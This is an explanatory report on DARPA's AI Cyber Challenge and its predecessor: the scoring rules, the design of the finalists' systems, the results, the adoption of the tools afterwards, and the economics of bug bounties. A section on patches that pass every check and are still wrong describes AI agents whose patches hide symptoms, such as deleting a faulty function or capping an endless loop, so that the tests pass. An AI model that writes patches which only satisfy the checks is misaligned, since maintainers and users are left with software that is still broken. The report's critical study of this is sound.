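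The part of Mayhem that reached users was mainly the part that is also useful to attackers. This doesn't mean the military used it for attack, and finding flaws in one's own aircraft is plainly defensive. But the contest had also produced automatic patches, and its scoring didn't cover the obstacles to using them.

The runner-up, GrammaTech, did keep automatic repair in a product called Proteus, which the military contracted for under the same program. According to another catalog entry, the Defense Innovation Unit's *GrammaTech, Inc*, Proteus could recommend patches, apply them if the user wished, and harden programs against flaws it had not found. The entry describes the tool's capabilities, so it doesn't show that users regularly let it repair their software.

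Cary writes that other competitors also sold their systems to security firms, but cites only one deal, the investment firm Five Points Capital's purchase of GrammaTech in 2019. GrammaTech was an established company with other products, so the sale is weak evidence of demand for its contest system.

ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security. It raised $38 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), before Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other firms, bought it in November 2025 for an undisclosed sum. Mayhem Security had nine employees at the time of the contest, according to DARPA's brochure for the final, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, and 11 at the sale, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. The technology had lasted nearly a decade and found paying users, but the company had stayed small. Bugcrowd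 called Mayhem Security an "AI offensive security provider". Offensive security is a trade term for testing systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

In 2021, Cary judged that defenders were using the contest's technology only piecemeal, mainly to find vulnerabilities, because they didn't trust it to patch software automatically. The history of Mayhem largely supports this, though legal risk and customers' priorities were also reasons.

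Cary also criticizes DARPA for dividing the follow-on research among separate programs, including Assured Micropatching, for repairs, and CHESS, in which people and machines searched for flaws together. Cary argues that this weakened the incentive to build complete systems and left researchers without a common public goal. A second contest might have improved the technology, but it would not have removed the legal obstacles to automatic patching. DARPA did not combine discovery and repair in a public competition again until the AI Cyber Challenge.

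## How did the AI Cyber Challenge reward repair, and what did its systems achieve?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA again asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. This time, the systems searched real open-source software instead of small programs written for the contest. Teams did not attack each other, and a patch earned three times as many points as a proof that a flaw existed.

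The most detailed account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organizers' data and all seven finalists' code. Many of its authors had competed, several on the winning team, and others worked for the company that ran the contest. This gave them unusually good access, but also some interest in how the contest looks.

### Money, models and real software

DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. The winning team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), puts the total prize money at $29.5 million.

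Each finalist received $2 million to spend on its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. After the final, DARPA awarded $4 million to Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori, a team of US and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million. In total, the teams received $14 million for reaching the final and $8.5 million for placing in the top three. For most finalists the contest resembled a one-year research grant with a possible bonus, so, as in 2016, it is hard to credit the results to the prizes alone.

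Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the scored round, each system could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

That round began on June 26, 2025, after three unscored practice rounds, and lasted about 143 hours. The builders could not interact with their systems during the round. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and whatever they needed to build the software.

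Zhang and colleagues count 53 tasks, 48 of which were scored. The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, including the data-transfer program curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and libraries that read PDF and Office files. In 16 of them, a system had 12 hours to search a project's entire code. In the other 32, it received a change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced.

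The organizers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not just recall a published fix. This made the flaws somewhat less realistic. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, describes in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) how the organizers added support for an invented protocol to curl. A few other planted flaws were back doors labeled with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them. The systems could also earn points for real flaws that nobody had planted, and they found some.

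The tasks relied on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. It supplies harnesses, small test programs that feed data into one part of a project. A proof of vulnerability had to work through one of these, so the results apply to software already prepared for fuzzing, which excludes much software.

DARPA had the teams agree to release their systems as open source after the final. Four teams released theirs on the day of the announcement, and DARPA said the rest would follow within weeks. Each finalist had already received $2 million, which made it easier to give up possible sales.

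### How the points worked

A system could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment of whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The ranges for the first three reflect time. A submission earned full points at the start of a task and half at the deadline.

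The assessments tested triage. During some tasks, the organizers sent out a report like those automatic code checkers produce, and each system had to judge whether the reported flaw existed. Five of the 13 reports were false. The system that was best at this, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, judged 10 of the 13 correctly.

The competition rewarded systems for grouping related outputs into bundles and penalized them for incorrect links. A maintainer would rather receive a crashing input and its repair in one message than as unconnected files.

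These scores reward finding and repair about equally in the earlier example of a team that needs 10 hours to find a flaw and 30 to repair it. The team can earn up to 2 points for finding the flaw and up to 6 for repairing it, or 0.2 points an hour for either. The reward for bundling a proof with its patch then shifts the incentive toward repair. According to Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the final, patches brought in 42% of all points before penalties, proofs 29% and bundles 26%.

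The organizers also penalized inaccuracy. Kim, Han and colleagues give the formula for each task:

*task score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)*

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score for the task. One that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power.

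Under this rule, an occasional wrong guess loses very few points. Suppose a system has earned 8 points on a task with one correct proof and one correct patch, and it could also submit a speculative patch for another flaw. If that patch is wrong, a third of the system's submissions are wrong, and it loses 1.2% of its score, or 0.1 points. A correct patch would add at least 3 points, so the guess is worth making even with only a 4% chance of being right. But six wrong patches alongside the two correct submissions would reduce the score by 32%, or 2.5 points.

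Zhang and colleagues say the organizers chose the nonlinear penalty to encourage experiments while discouraging spam. That is reasonable for a research contest, but a volunteer maintainer who has to read every patch would probably prefer a much stricter rule.

### Testing patches against every team's proofs

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved. This rule put systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery at a disadvantage, because they had few flaws to patch. It also made the contest a worse measure of repair than of discovery.

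For the final, the organizers ran each patch against the proofs that all seven teams had submitted. A system could now earn points for repairing a flaw it had never triggered. Three teams tried this cautiously. Theori's system, for example, waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done.

The change also made the test harder to pass by luck. In the earlier image example, a system might find a crashing file with 300 colors and write a patch that rejects only files with 300 colors. The patch would stop that file but fail when the organizers tried a rival's file with 257 colors.

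The semifinal rule would not have rewarded some of the repairs made to the network tool shadowsocks. The project contained five planted flaws that repeated one mistake at different places in a long function. Three systems repaired some of these flaws without proofs for them. Two of the three normally needed a proof before they could write a patch, but after proving one instance, they recognized the pattern and fixed the others too.

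After the contest, the organizers also checked the patches by hand. Teams therefore had to produce patches that were correct, not just able to pass tests, according to *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the winning system's repair software.

### From code to submitted patch

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, handled a task in roughly these steps:

1. A manager program compiled the project in several versions and divided the available money between searching and repairing.
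2. Several fuzzers ran side by side and exchanged promising inputs. Language models read the code and generated more inputs, often by writing short programs that produced files in the right format.
3. When an input caused a crash, the manager ran it again in a copy of the organizers' setup. It compared the crash with earlier ones to discard duplicates, then submitted the proof.
4. The repair software checked whether one of its existing patches already stopped the crash. If none did, it passed the crash to AI agents that searched the code for the cause and wrote a patch.
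5. Atlantis compiled the patched program, ran the crashing input and the project's own tests, and submitted the first patch that passed.
6. The manager bundled the patch with its proof and, where possible, with an assessment of a report.

Atlantis had eight repair agents of different designs, including two that anyone could download. During development, Kim, Min and colleagues noticed that some agents quickly wrote bad patches, for instance by deleting the faulty function. Such patches could still pass if a project had few tests, so the team let the agents it trusted more go first.

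Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, followed a more fixed procedure. Its builders broke the work into small steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. They also chose cheaper models because they thought a well-divided problem didn't need the best one. Four agents worked on each patch in turn. The first diagnosed the cause of the bug, the second chose a way to fix it, the third wrote the code, and the fourth analyzed failed attempts and suggested corrections.

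Theori's RoboDuck gave language models the most freedom. Models and a conventional code checker read the program and listed suspected flaws. RoboDuck then ranked the suspects and tried to prove the likely ones. One agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another adjusted the input until the program failed. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes fuzzing as RoboDuck's fallback when the agents did not succeed. The fuzzer could start from the agents' failed attempts.

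Atlantis spent about $103,000 in the final, Buttercup $40,000 and RoboDuck $32,000. RoboDuck earned the most points per dollar. However, nobody has run the three designs under equal conditions, and technical failures affected their scores too much for the ranking to show which approach is best.

### What the systems found and repaired

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that DARPA had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA first reported these results as 77% and 61% because it believed it had planted 70 flaws, and later corrected the total. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's corrected text describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams repaired 80% of the flaws they identified.

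These are combined results, but a software project would normally run one system. Atlantis found the most flaws (43) and repaired the most (31), apparently including some real ones. Buttercup found 28 and repaired 19. The systems had partly different strengths, so a user would have to run several to get near the combined figures.

DARPA's program manager Andrew Carney compared the two rounds in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*:

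| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The table uses the corrected total for the final. This is a large improvement in less than a year, but it has several possible causes. The teams had another $2 million each, bigger computing budgets and looser limits on how they ran their systems. The organizers had changed the flaws, the projects and the rule about patches. Language models had also improved, and the teams used models in the final that did not exist at the time of the semifinal, so some of the gain would have come without the contest.

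DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost per success, where a proof, a patch, an assessment and a bundle each count as one. It is therefore not the price of a repair, since a single repaired flaw could count several times.

Even so, the average of $152 per success is surprisingly low. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates. The average probably includes many repeated proofs, since one system submitted over 1,200 for the same flaw.

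The same spending works out to about $3,600 for each of the 99 patches that the organizers accepted, including the cost of finding the flaws. Some of those patches came from different teams repairing the same flaw. The figure leaves out the years of development, which cost far more than the final.

### Reliability decided the ranking

The final scores differed widely:

| Team | Score | Points from proofs | Points from patches | Patches judged | Correct |
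|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 63 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3 | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in score to whether the systems kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring about halfway through. The likely trigger was a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software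 and finished sixth.

Atlantis failed too, on every task from one Java library, but it scored in all seven phases of the round. Team Atlanta wrote that the contest had "demanded extreme engineering reliability" alongside new methods. Reliability matters to defenders, who won't keep using a tool that stops after two days. But a contest that gives each system one attempt is a crude measure of reliability, since a full disk can keep months of good research from showing in the score.

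Strategy also affected the ranking. Before penalties, Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, more than any other team, and finished 8.7 points behind. Most of its wrong patches, like those of All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, came in bursts on one or two tasks, possibly because the systems wrote many patches in parallel without checking for duplicates. Shellphish, which had come third in 2016, built a more cautious system that fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. All of its patches were correct, but it submitted only 11 and lost points by waiting.

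All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain also shows how AI has made such a contest easier to enter. It describes how one of the smallest teams came fourth with a system that had over 90% of its code written by AI.

### How much basic tools could do

To separate ability from accidents, Zhang and colleagues tested simple techniques on the same 63 flaws in a laboratory. Ordinary parallel fuzzing, without any language model, found 34 of them. To test repair, they gave two AI agents a crashing input and the error report for each flaw. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, correctly repaired 33 flaws, and MultiRetrieval, one of the simpler agents in Atlantis, correctly repaired 31. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that did only these basics, but did them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

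The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java programs. Fuzzing struggles when a program accepts only carefully structured data. For example, one flaw in a library for Office files could be triggered only by a valid spreadsheet. Random changes mostly produce files that the program rejects before it reaches the flawed code. A language model can work out the format from the source code and write a file that the program accepts. Most of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the systems a recent code change, which indicated where to look.

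The contest systems fixed 16 flaws that neither agent had fixed in the laboratory, and missed nine that at least one agent had fixed. This comparison is about the best available evidence of what the contest added beyond existing tools. A general coding tool not built for the contest could already do much of the repair work, at least when given proof of the flaw. The contest systems could also find the flaws, repair some harder ones and run the whole process without help. But the comparison favors the agents, which worked on one flaw at a time under ideal conditions and never had to manage dozens of tasks at once.

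### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

A system can automatically check that a patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the input that crashed the original, and passes the project's tests, but passing these checks doesn't show that the patch is correct.

One of the software flaws in the contest was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives such as ZIP files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. An attacker can include a link that points outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive and use it to reach files elsewhere on the computer. The correct repair checks where each link leads and leaves harmless links alone.

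One agent's patch instead changed the links in an archive during unpacking, from relative locations ("the file next to this one") to absolute ones ("the file at this exact place on this disk"). The program compiled, the attack no longer worked, and the project's tests passed. But ordinary users who unpack an archive and later move the folder may now find that its links are broken. The tests did not cover this, so only a person who read the patch and understood the library's purpose would catch it.

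Such mistakes were common. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts found 20 of those patches, or 38%, to be wrong. They also found 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches, or 46%, to be wrong. Claude Code therefore repaired 52% of the flaws, rather than the 84% suggested by the automatic checks.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For instance, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might just stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but missed another, or introduced a new bug.

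The more careful contest systems did better. Of the patches they submitted, Atlantis got 16% wrong and Buttercup got 21% wrong. Systems with high accuracy tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a language model criticize the patch. These precautions reduce errors, but they can't establish what a program's users expect of it.

The agents in this test ran on models from 2025, so current agents probably make fewer mistakes. Members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, retested ten combinations of agents and newer models on 63 crashes from the final (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues describe the newer generation's performance as striking.

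Checking the patches is still a large part of the work. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and reviewing them took a week of expert labor. The organizers paid for that kind of review in the contest, but elsewhere it usually falls to the maintainer.

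## Did defenders use the AI Cyber Challenge's tools afterwards?

The flaws that DARPA planted for the final existed only in the organizers' copies of the software, so repairing them protected nobody. But the systems also found real flaws in the same projects. The organizers left planted flaws out of eight of the 48 scored tasks to test whether the systems could find real ones.

### Real flaws from the final

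Counts of the real flaws differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) repeats that figure. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the organizers' data, count 25 in 10 projects and report that the systems patched 12 of those flaws. *Hack to the Future* (Woeste) reports that outside engineers reproduced 27. The numbers probably differ because the checking continued after DARPA's announcement, and because one mistake can crash a program in several places, so the same crashes might be counted as one flaw or several.

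Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which oversaw the checking. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce every flaw before anyone reported it, so that maintainers would not have to sort through false reports. In several cases the maintainers also received a patch that one of the systems had written. Woeste doesn't say how many of these patches the maintainers accepted.

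Some of the 27 flaws were real but not worth a maintainer's time:

- Some projects had already fixed them. Woeste suspects that the teams brought this about themselves by giving the projects new fuzzing harnesses, which found the same bugs before Ada Logics had finished.
- Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found one of them, though the project had not yet fixed it.
- Others fell outside a project's threat model, its statement of which dangers it tries to guard against. Apache POI, a library that reads Office files, tells developers to expect any type of exception when it processes a document. A file that makes POI fail is therefore not a security flaw by the project's own standard.

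The contest accepted any input that made a program fail as proof of a vulnerability, so the systems had no reason to read a project's threat model. This affects how to interpret the counts of flaws. Four of Zhang and colleagues' 25 flaws seem to have been in POI, and most of the flaws in Java programs made the program run out of memory or stack space. Such failures can stop a service but rarely let an attacker take over a computer. Woeste suggests that future systems check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

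### A second prize, for real software

After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important software. The Record reports that the money was meant to help the teams make their systems usable for critical infrastructure organizations. Each of the seven teams could earn up to $200,000, with at most $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed which projects the teams chose and tracked how they dealt with maintainers.

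The offer ended in March 2026. By then, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists' total had reached 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects. The projects included Android, Linux and the databases SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid $830,000, or 59% of the money available.

The cap encouraged teams to spread their work across many projects. A team could earn at most $10,000 per project, however many flaws it found, so it had to work on at least 20 projects to earn the full $200,000. This brought more projects into the program but gave teams little financial reason to search any of them thoroughly.

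It is hard to tell how much of this work the second prize caused. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain began searching real projects in October 2025 and reported more than 40 flaws in January 2026, while the offer was open. But the teams also had reputations to build and, in some cases, products to sell. Andrew Carney, DARPA's program manager, told Cybersecurity Dive that they kept finding and patching flaws after the payments stopped. The second prize may have affected which projects the teams searched more than it affected their decision to search.

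DARPA also offered little money for work on real software, less than 5% of what it had set aside for the contest itself.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The 83 vulnerabilities are those found, whether or not they were fixed. Some teams have published counts of flaws found and flaws fixed for their work since the final. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, has the longest record, which its builders describe on its website. They have since rebuilt it as *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026). Team Atlanta's figures come from OSS-CRS, a framework for running the contest's tools that Chin, Kim and colleagues introduced in *OSS-CRS* (2026).

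| Work since the final | Flaws found | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain, by February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| FuzzingBrain V2, by May 2026 | 41 | 19 | 26 | 23 |
| Team Atlanta, by March 2026 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Team Atlanta, later count | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |

Some rows overlap, so their counts can't be added up. Team Atlanta's later count, which Woeste reports, probably includes the earlier 10, and the two FuzzingBrain counts may include some of the same flaws. Woeste also credits 42-b3yond-6ug with finding 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other programs, but doesn't say how many have been fixed.

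More than half of FuzzingBrain's reports had led to a fix, which is good evidence that maintainers took them seriously. Its builders say fewer than 5% of its reports were false. The organizers supplied the harnesses during the contest, but FuzzingBrain now writes its own. A language model identifies the functions in a project that handle untrusted data and writes harnesses for them, which fuzzers then run for 20 hours or more. Because a badly written harness can crash a correct program, the builders check whether each crash could happen in normal use. They then send the maintainer a small input that causes the crash, an explanation and often a proposed patch.

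One of the bugs they found was in simdutf, a library that converts text between formats. Certain text could make it read past the end of its reserved memory. The maintainers soon released a fix, which could protect many people because the popular JavaScript system Node.js depends on simdutf.

Other projects were slower. BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of its five reported flaws, although the printing system CUPS had fixed all six of its own. FuzzingBrain's builders also list Libmodbus, which communicates with industrial equipment, and V2xHub, which connects vehicles with roadside equipment, as having long patch cycles. Two V2xHub flaws that the builders rated high severity had no recorded fix in February 2026. Software close to physical infrastructure may therefore benefit later than better-staffed projects, but a handful of projects is weak evidence of a pattern.

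Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws with their own patches rather than ones written by AI, and the published totals don't separate the two. The figures are therefore better evidence that the contest's systems help defenders find flaws than that they help fix them. In every row of the table, the people who built the system also ran it.

### How maintainers received the work

In February 2026, *What's in the SOSS?*, a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), described how the teams were learning to approach maintainers. OpenSSF is part of the Linux Foundation and had advised the contest's organizers. Some teams had first contacted projects by submitting a patch directly to their queue of proposed changes, which some projects found too aggressive. A group of finalists and OpenSSF staff suggested opening a discussion first, explaining what the system had found and how,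 and attaching the patch for the maintainer to consider.

The CUPS maintainers were very appreciative, according to the podcast. They received new fuzzing harnesses as well as bug reports and patches, so they could keep testing the software after the team moved on. OpenSSF also arranged for a Linux kernel maintainer to advise 42-b3yond-6ug on making its system more effective. None of this counted toward a team's score in the final.

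The results for curl, a target in the final, were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues list three real flaws that the contest's systems found in it. Yet in October 2025, more than two months after DARPA announced the winners, curl's maintainer wrote in *AIxCC curl details* that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans. The project chose a tool from AISLE, a company that was not a finalist. AISLE says its tool has found 35 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities in curl and 160 other bugs. Those figures are the vendor's own, but the project's choice shows that at least one well-known maintainer wanted such a tool and got it elsewhere.

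### Why the released systems were hard to run

All seven teams released their code, as the rules required. Chin and colleagues examined it more than half a year after the final and concluded that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and were presenting their own solution, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Four of the other teams had released a local version of their system or instructions for running it locally, but the obstacles Chin and colleagues describe are concrete.

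The biggest obstacle was the systems' dependence on the cloud computing environment that the organizers had provided, and which the organizers shut down after the final. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and over 40 terabytes of storage, and it could not search a new project without its original setup. Language models added to the expense. Without a spending limit, a single run of one of the systems could cost more than $1,000 an hour. DARPA had given teams large budgets so that money would not hold back their research, so the teams had little reason to build something a volunteer could afford.

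Each team had also built its own software for tracking costs, calling language models and testing patches. When a model provider changes its service, every team has to update its system separately. Because the parts of each system were tightly connected, nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's repair agent.

OSS-CRS is a common base for such tools. A user chooses a project and lists the tools to run in a single settings file. OSS-CRS then installs the tools, compiles the project and starts the search. Each tool gets a fixed share of processors and memory, and a budget for language models. Once a tool has spent its budget, OSS-CRS blocks its further requests to the models. The tools put their crashing inputs and patches in a shared folder, so one team's repair agent can use crashes found by another team's fuzzer without either team changing its code to suit the other.

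Chin and colleagues moved three flaw-finding parts of Atlantis to OSS-CRS in about eight person-days. That is very little work compared with a two-year competition, which suggests that a sponsor could have funded the conversion cheaply. However, the conversion left out some components, and the first version used a repair tool from outside Atlantis.

To test the result, they searched eight open-source projects on one machine, with a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 per run for language models. They found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. If they ran it once per project, the language models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. That excludes the cost of the machine and the time people spent reviewing every patch before sending it to maintainers. Still, $400 is far less than the $103,000 or so that Atlantis spent in the final.

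OSS-CRS became an OpenSSF project in April 2026. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, explains that the foundation gives people from different teams a neutral place to maintain the software together. It also provides people to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. FuzzingBrain has also moved to OpenSSF, and Woeste reports that the foundation has accepted a third tool.

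People still need to check AI-written patches. Members of the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. OSS-CRS can collect patches from several tools and choose the one most likely to be correct. According to Diecks, this always did at least as well as the best single tool, but the chosen patch still needs review.

### Hospitals, power plants and utilities

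DARPA (2025) justified the contest by pointing out that hospitals, power plants and utilities depend on open-source software. Its partner agency, ARPA-H, titled the announcement of the results *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI’s Power to secure America’s hospitals*. Helping open-source maintainers was not the contest's main purpose.

Few critical infrastructure organizations have used the systems directly. DARPA has briefed several of the councils through which infrastructure industries coordinate with the government, and has introduced teams to individual operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the third-placed team Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that these introductions had "varying degrees of success". Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations to search for vulnerabilities. Some of those that declined did not understand how an AI system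 would work in their environment, and some thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but could not get permission, which Nighswander described as the biggest limitation so far.

These obstacles have little to do with how well the systems find flaws, so a contest that scored only technical performance could not have revealed them. Theori has had more success selling its system, now named Xint, to other businesses. Theori has also used Xint to find flaws in widely used software, including the databases Postgres and MariaDB.

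According to Cybersecurity Dive, the most successful project so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said that the team had fixed many vulnerabilities by working closely with healthcare providers and their suppliers, but he did not give a number.

Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this work. Its contest system, Buttercup, works on source code, the text that programmers write. But a medical device's software, called firmware, usually comes as binary code, the compiled instructions that the device's processor runs. Binary code is much harder for language models to interpret because it doesn't resemble ordinary language. Without the source code, a system also can't simply change one line and compile the program again.

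DARPA's 2016 contest used binary programs, while the AI Cyber Challenge used source code. That made the second contest more like the work of open-source maintainers but less like that of a hospital protecting devices whose source code it has never seen.

Theori and Trail of Bits also had to adapt their systems for customers, who have software in many forms and want reports that a person can read. The contest had supplied projects in a standard form and accepted results as data for a scoring program. OSS-CRS works only with projects already prepared for OSS-Fuzz, so it doesn't solve the problem of handling software in other forms.

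The contest required systems to test their own patches, an ability that might suit infrastructure particularly well because operators often run unusual equipment and struggle to test whether a patch will break it. Carney said that a lot of time in conversations with infrastructure organizations is spent on this ability. But operators would need tests that reflect how their own equipment behaves.

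Infrastructure can also benefit indirectly. Manufacturers build open-source packages into their devices, so repairing one package could eventually protect many devices. Team Atlanta, for example, found flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts up many kinds of embedded devices. If a hospital's infusion pump used U-Boot, the pump would become safer only after U-Boot's maintainers fixed the flaw, the manufacturer tested and released new firmware, and the hospital installed it. Carney sees such indirect repairs as a way to help even manufacturers that don't want to deal with the teams. That is plausible, but nobody has published how many devices have received them.

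Other companies have begun similar work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic started pairing its models and engineers with established security firms in October 2026 to protect infrastructure and scan open-source software. Infrastructure operators may accept help more readily from a firm they already employ than from an unfamiliar contest winner.

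In November the security firm Forescout reported on its search of 10 programs that connect embedded devices to networks, many of them in critical infrastructure. Its researchers and their AI tools found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, work they estimated would otherwise have taken nine months (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

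## Do bug bounties make software safer now that AI finds flaws?

AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, but most bug bounty money still pays for finding them. Whether that money makes software safer depends on who else would have found the same flaws and whether anyone has time to fix them.

### From report to repair

The open-source project curl ran a bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. Its data-transfer software has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how the project handled a report:

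1. A researcher sent the report through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others. Only the researcher and curl's security team could read it.
2. One of the team's seven members usually replied within an hour. Several of them then checked the claim, which took anywhere from hours to days. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to curl's public list.
3. If the vulnerability was real, the team and the researcher agreed on its severity (low, medium, high or critical) and worked out a first patch.
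4. The team published the patch and a description of the flaw, usually with the next regular release.

The researcher also received a reward. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), the amount typically depends on the flaw's severity and the software it affects. Some AI companies pay in a similar way for tricks that defeat their models' safeguards.

Bug bounties pay the finder, but maintainers do most of the work. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists what a report can require of them: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code, and writing a detailed public advisory.

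*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that attackers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will. Bounties therefore mainly give honest people a reason to look for flaws.

### Is a flaw worth finding?

Finding a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, and Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that this happens often enough. If nobody else would have found the flaw, announcing the patch causes attacks that would never have happened. By Rescorla's rule, reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

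*p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw if the first finder kept quiet. Private damage comes from attackers who exploit the flaw in secret, and public damage from those who learn about it once the patch comes out.

Suppose secret attacks would cost $9 million and attacks after the announcement $1 million:

| Chance that an attacker would find the flaw | Expected damage if the finder keeps quiet | Damage if the finder reports it | Benefit of reporting |
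|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $0.57 million | $1 million | −$0.43 million |
| 12.7% | $1.27 million | $1 million | $0.27 million |
| 21.9% | $2.19 million | $1 million | $1.19 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the first three percentages come from studies of how often a second person finds the same flaw. With these amounts, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of a second discovery is above 10%. If secret attacks would do only as much damage as public ones, that threshold rises to 50%. If users instead install patches fast enough to halve the public damage, the threshold falls from 10% to 5.3%, and reporting is worthwhile at every rate in the table.

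Finding flaws could also help if a program has a limited number of them and each repair removes one, because attackers would eventually have trouble finding any. Rescorla looked for this effect in flaws discovered between 1997 and 2002 and found only very weak signs of it. On the most favorable reading, half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. But the data were also consistent with no depletion, which would mean that the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people will almost never find the same one, and reporting does more harm than good.

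Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that Rescorla's database often misdated when flaws entered the code. Ozment collected better dates for one version of the operating system OpenBSD, and two statistical models that fit the data suggested that its flaws were running out. He cautioned that models in which flaws don't run out might fit too. His larger 2006 study with Stuart Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code did decline over time, though the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated.

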